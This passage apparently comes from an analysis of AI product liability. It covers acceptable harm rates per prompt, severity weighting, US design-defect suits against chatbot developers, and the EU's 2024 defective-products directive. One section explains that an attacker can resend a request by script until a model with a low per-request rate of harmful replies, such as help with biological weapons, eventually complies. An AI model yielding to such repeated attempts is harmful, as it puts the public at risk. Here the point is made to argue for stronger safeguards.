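| Available change at acceptable cost | A $1,000 check would prevent $49,000 of damage | A dangerous model passes if no affordable remedy exists |

A limit on the rate for each prompt avoids dilution, but it is almost as hard to meet as a limit of zero. If one prompt in 10,000 is over the limit, a random sample of 100,000 prompts has a 99.995% chance of including at least one such prompt. The limit therefore has to allow some exceptions or apply only to prompts that the developer could reasonably have tested.

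A daily count measures how much harm the public bears, which is useful to a regulator but is a poor measure of the model's quality. Neither a rate nor a count distinguishes minor harms from disasters. A one-in-100 chance of a $50 loss has an expected cost of 50 cents per request, while a one-in-a-billion chance of a $10 billion disaster has an expected cost of $10. Weighting by severity ranks the disaster as the greater risk, even though it is ten million times less likely.

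The best reason to call a model defective is that a practical change would have made it safer, because this shows something the developer should have done differently. But some models may be too dangerous to release even if nobody knows how to improve them, so the standard also needs a limit on severe risks.

### Harms for which a low rate may not be enough

For a harm such as help with a biological weapon, there are good reasons to reject any standard based on an acceptable rate. One is that a low rate protects people much less from a determined attacker, who can keep asking, than from accidents. If the probability of harm is one in 404 per request, a script that resends the request has an even chance of success within 280 attempts. At one in a million, it needs about 693,000 attempts, which is still feasible if nothing limits repeated requests.

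Liability also deters less when the harm is very large, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If the limit on the chance of harm is low enough, it may be impossible to check, because checking would require too many clean runs and too accurate a judge. The people in danger also haven't agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the model.

Someone persuaded by these points could require safeguards that don't depend on which tokens happen to be sampled, such as a separate filter and a limit on repeated attempts, or could oppose releasing the model. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would leave room for a similar view. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would allow claims over a "manifestly unreasonable" design, a phrase it doesn't define, as well as claims based on a reasonable alternative design.

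Filters also fail at some rate, and choosing between two filters requires comparing their rates. A developer can make that comparison without agreeing to release the model once the rate is low enough. For severe harms, a high measured rate is a strong reason to withhold a model. Because the tests may have missed the prompts that cause the harm, a low rate is a much weaker reason to release it.

### Recent US cases

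Plaintiffs in the United States have mostly challenged the design of AI products. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes a common strategy of suing over the product as users experience it, including its default settings and safeguards, to avoid disputes over whether a particular output is protected speech. JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* lists the claims of parents who sued a chatbot's developer after their child died by suicide in April 2025. The claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence, but not manufacturing defect.

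In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims against a chatbot app to proceed in 2025. Lawyers disagree about how much the court decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) reports that the court treated the app as a product as long as the defect was in its design, not in the ideas or expressions within it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* states that the question remained open. On the first reading, a claimant would do better to challenge a temperature setting or a missing refusal check than the harmful sentence itself.

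### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new product-liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Under the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product even if customers only use it online, and a company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so a company might argue that a harmful reply is information, like the contents of an e-book. A claimant would answer that running the software caused the damage.

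A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. The company's ceiling of one in 100,000 doesn't determine what safety the public may expect, and a company can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, so the low-compute refusal check would be only part of a claimant's case. The public is entitled to expect more safety from especially risky products, such as life-sustaining medical devices. A court may find such a device defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, without proof that the device itself is faulty.

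The claimant normally has to prove the defect, but courts must presume one if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required or breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. They must also presume one after an "obvious malfunction" in reasonably foreseeable use, as when a glass bottle explodes. It is unclear whether a single harmful reply would count as one. Foreseeable use means lawful and predictable behaviour, so the presumption would help someone who asked an innocent question and got dangerous advice more than someone who asked for help with a crime.

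If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. Resampling could then be useful evidence even if nobody kept the seed. But the directive doesn't cover every kind of harm. A family may have a claim if an agent permanently deletes its photographs, but a company that loses its business database does not.

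The company can still avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. That would be hard to argue for the request in the running example, because 2,000 test runs would have had a 99.3% chance of producing "Sure" at least once. The defence would be more plausible for an unusual prompt with a one-in-ten-million chance of harm.
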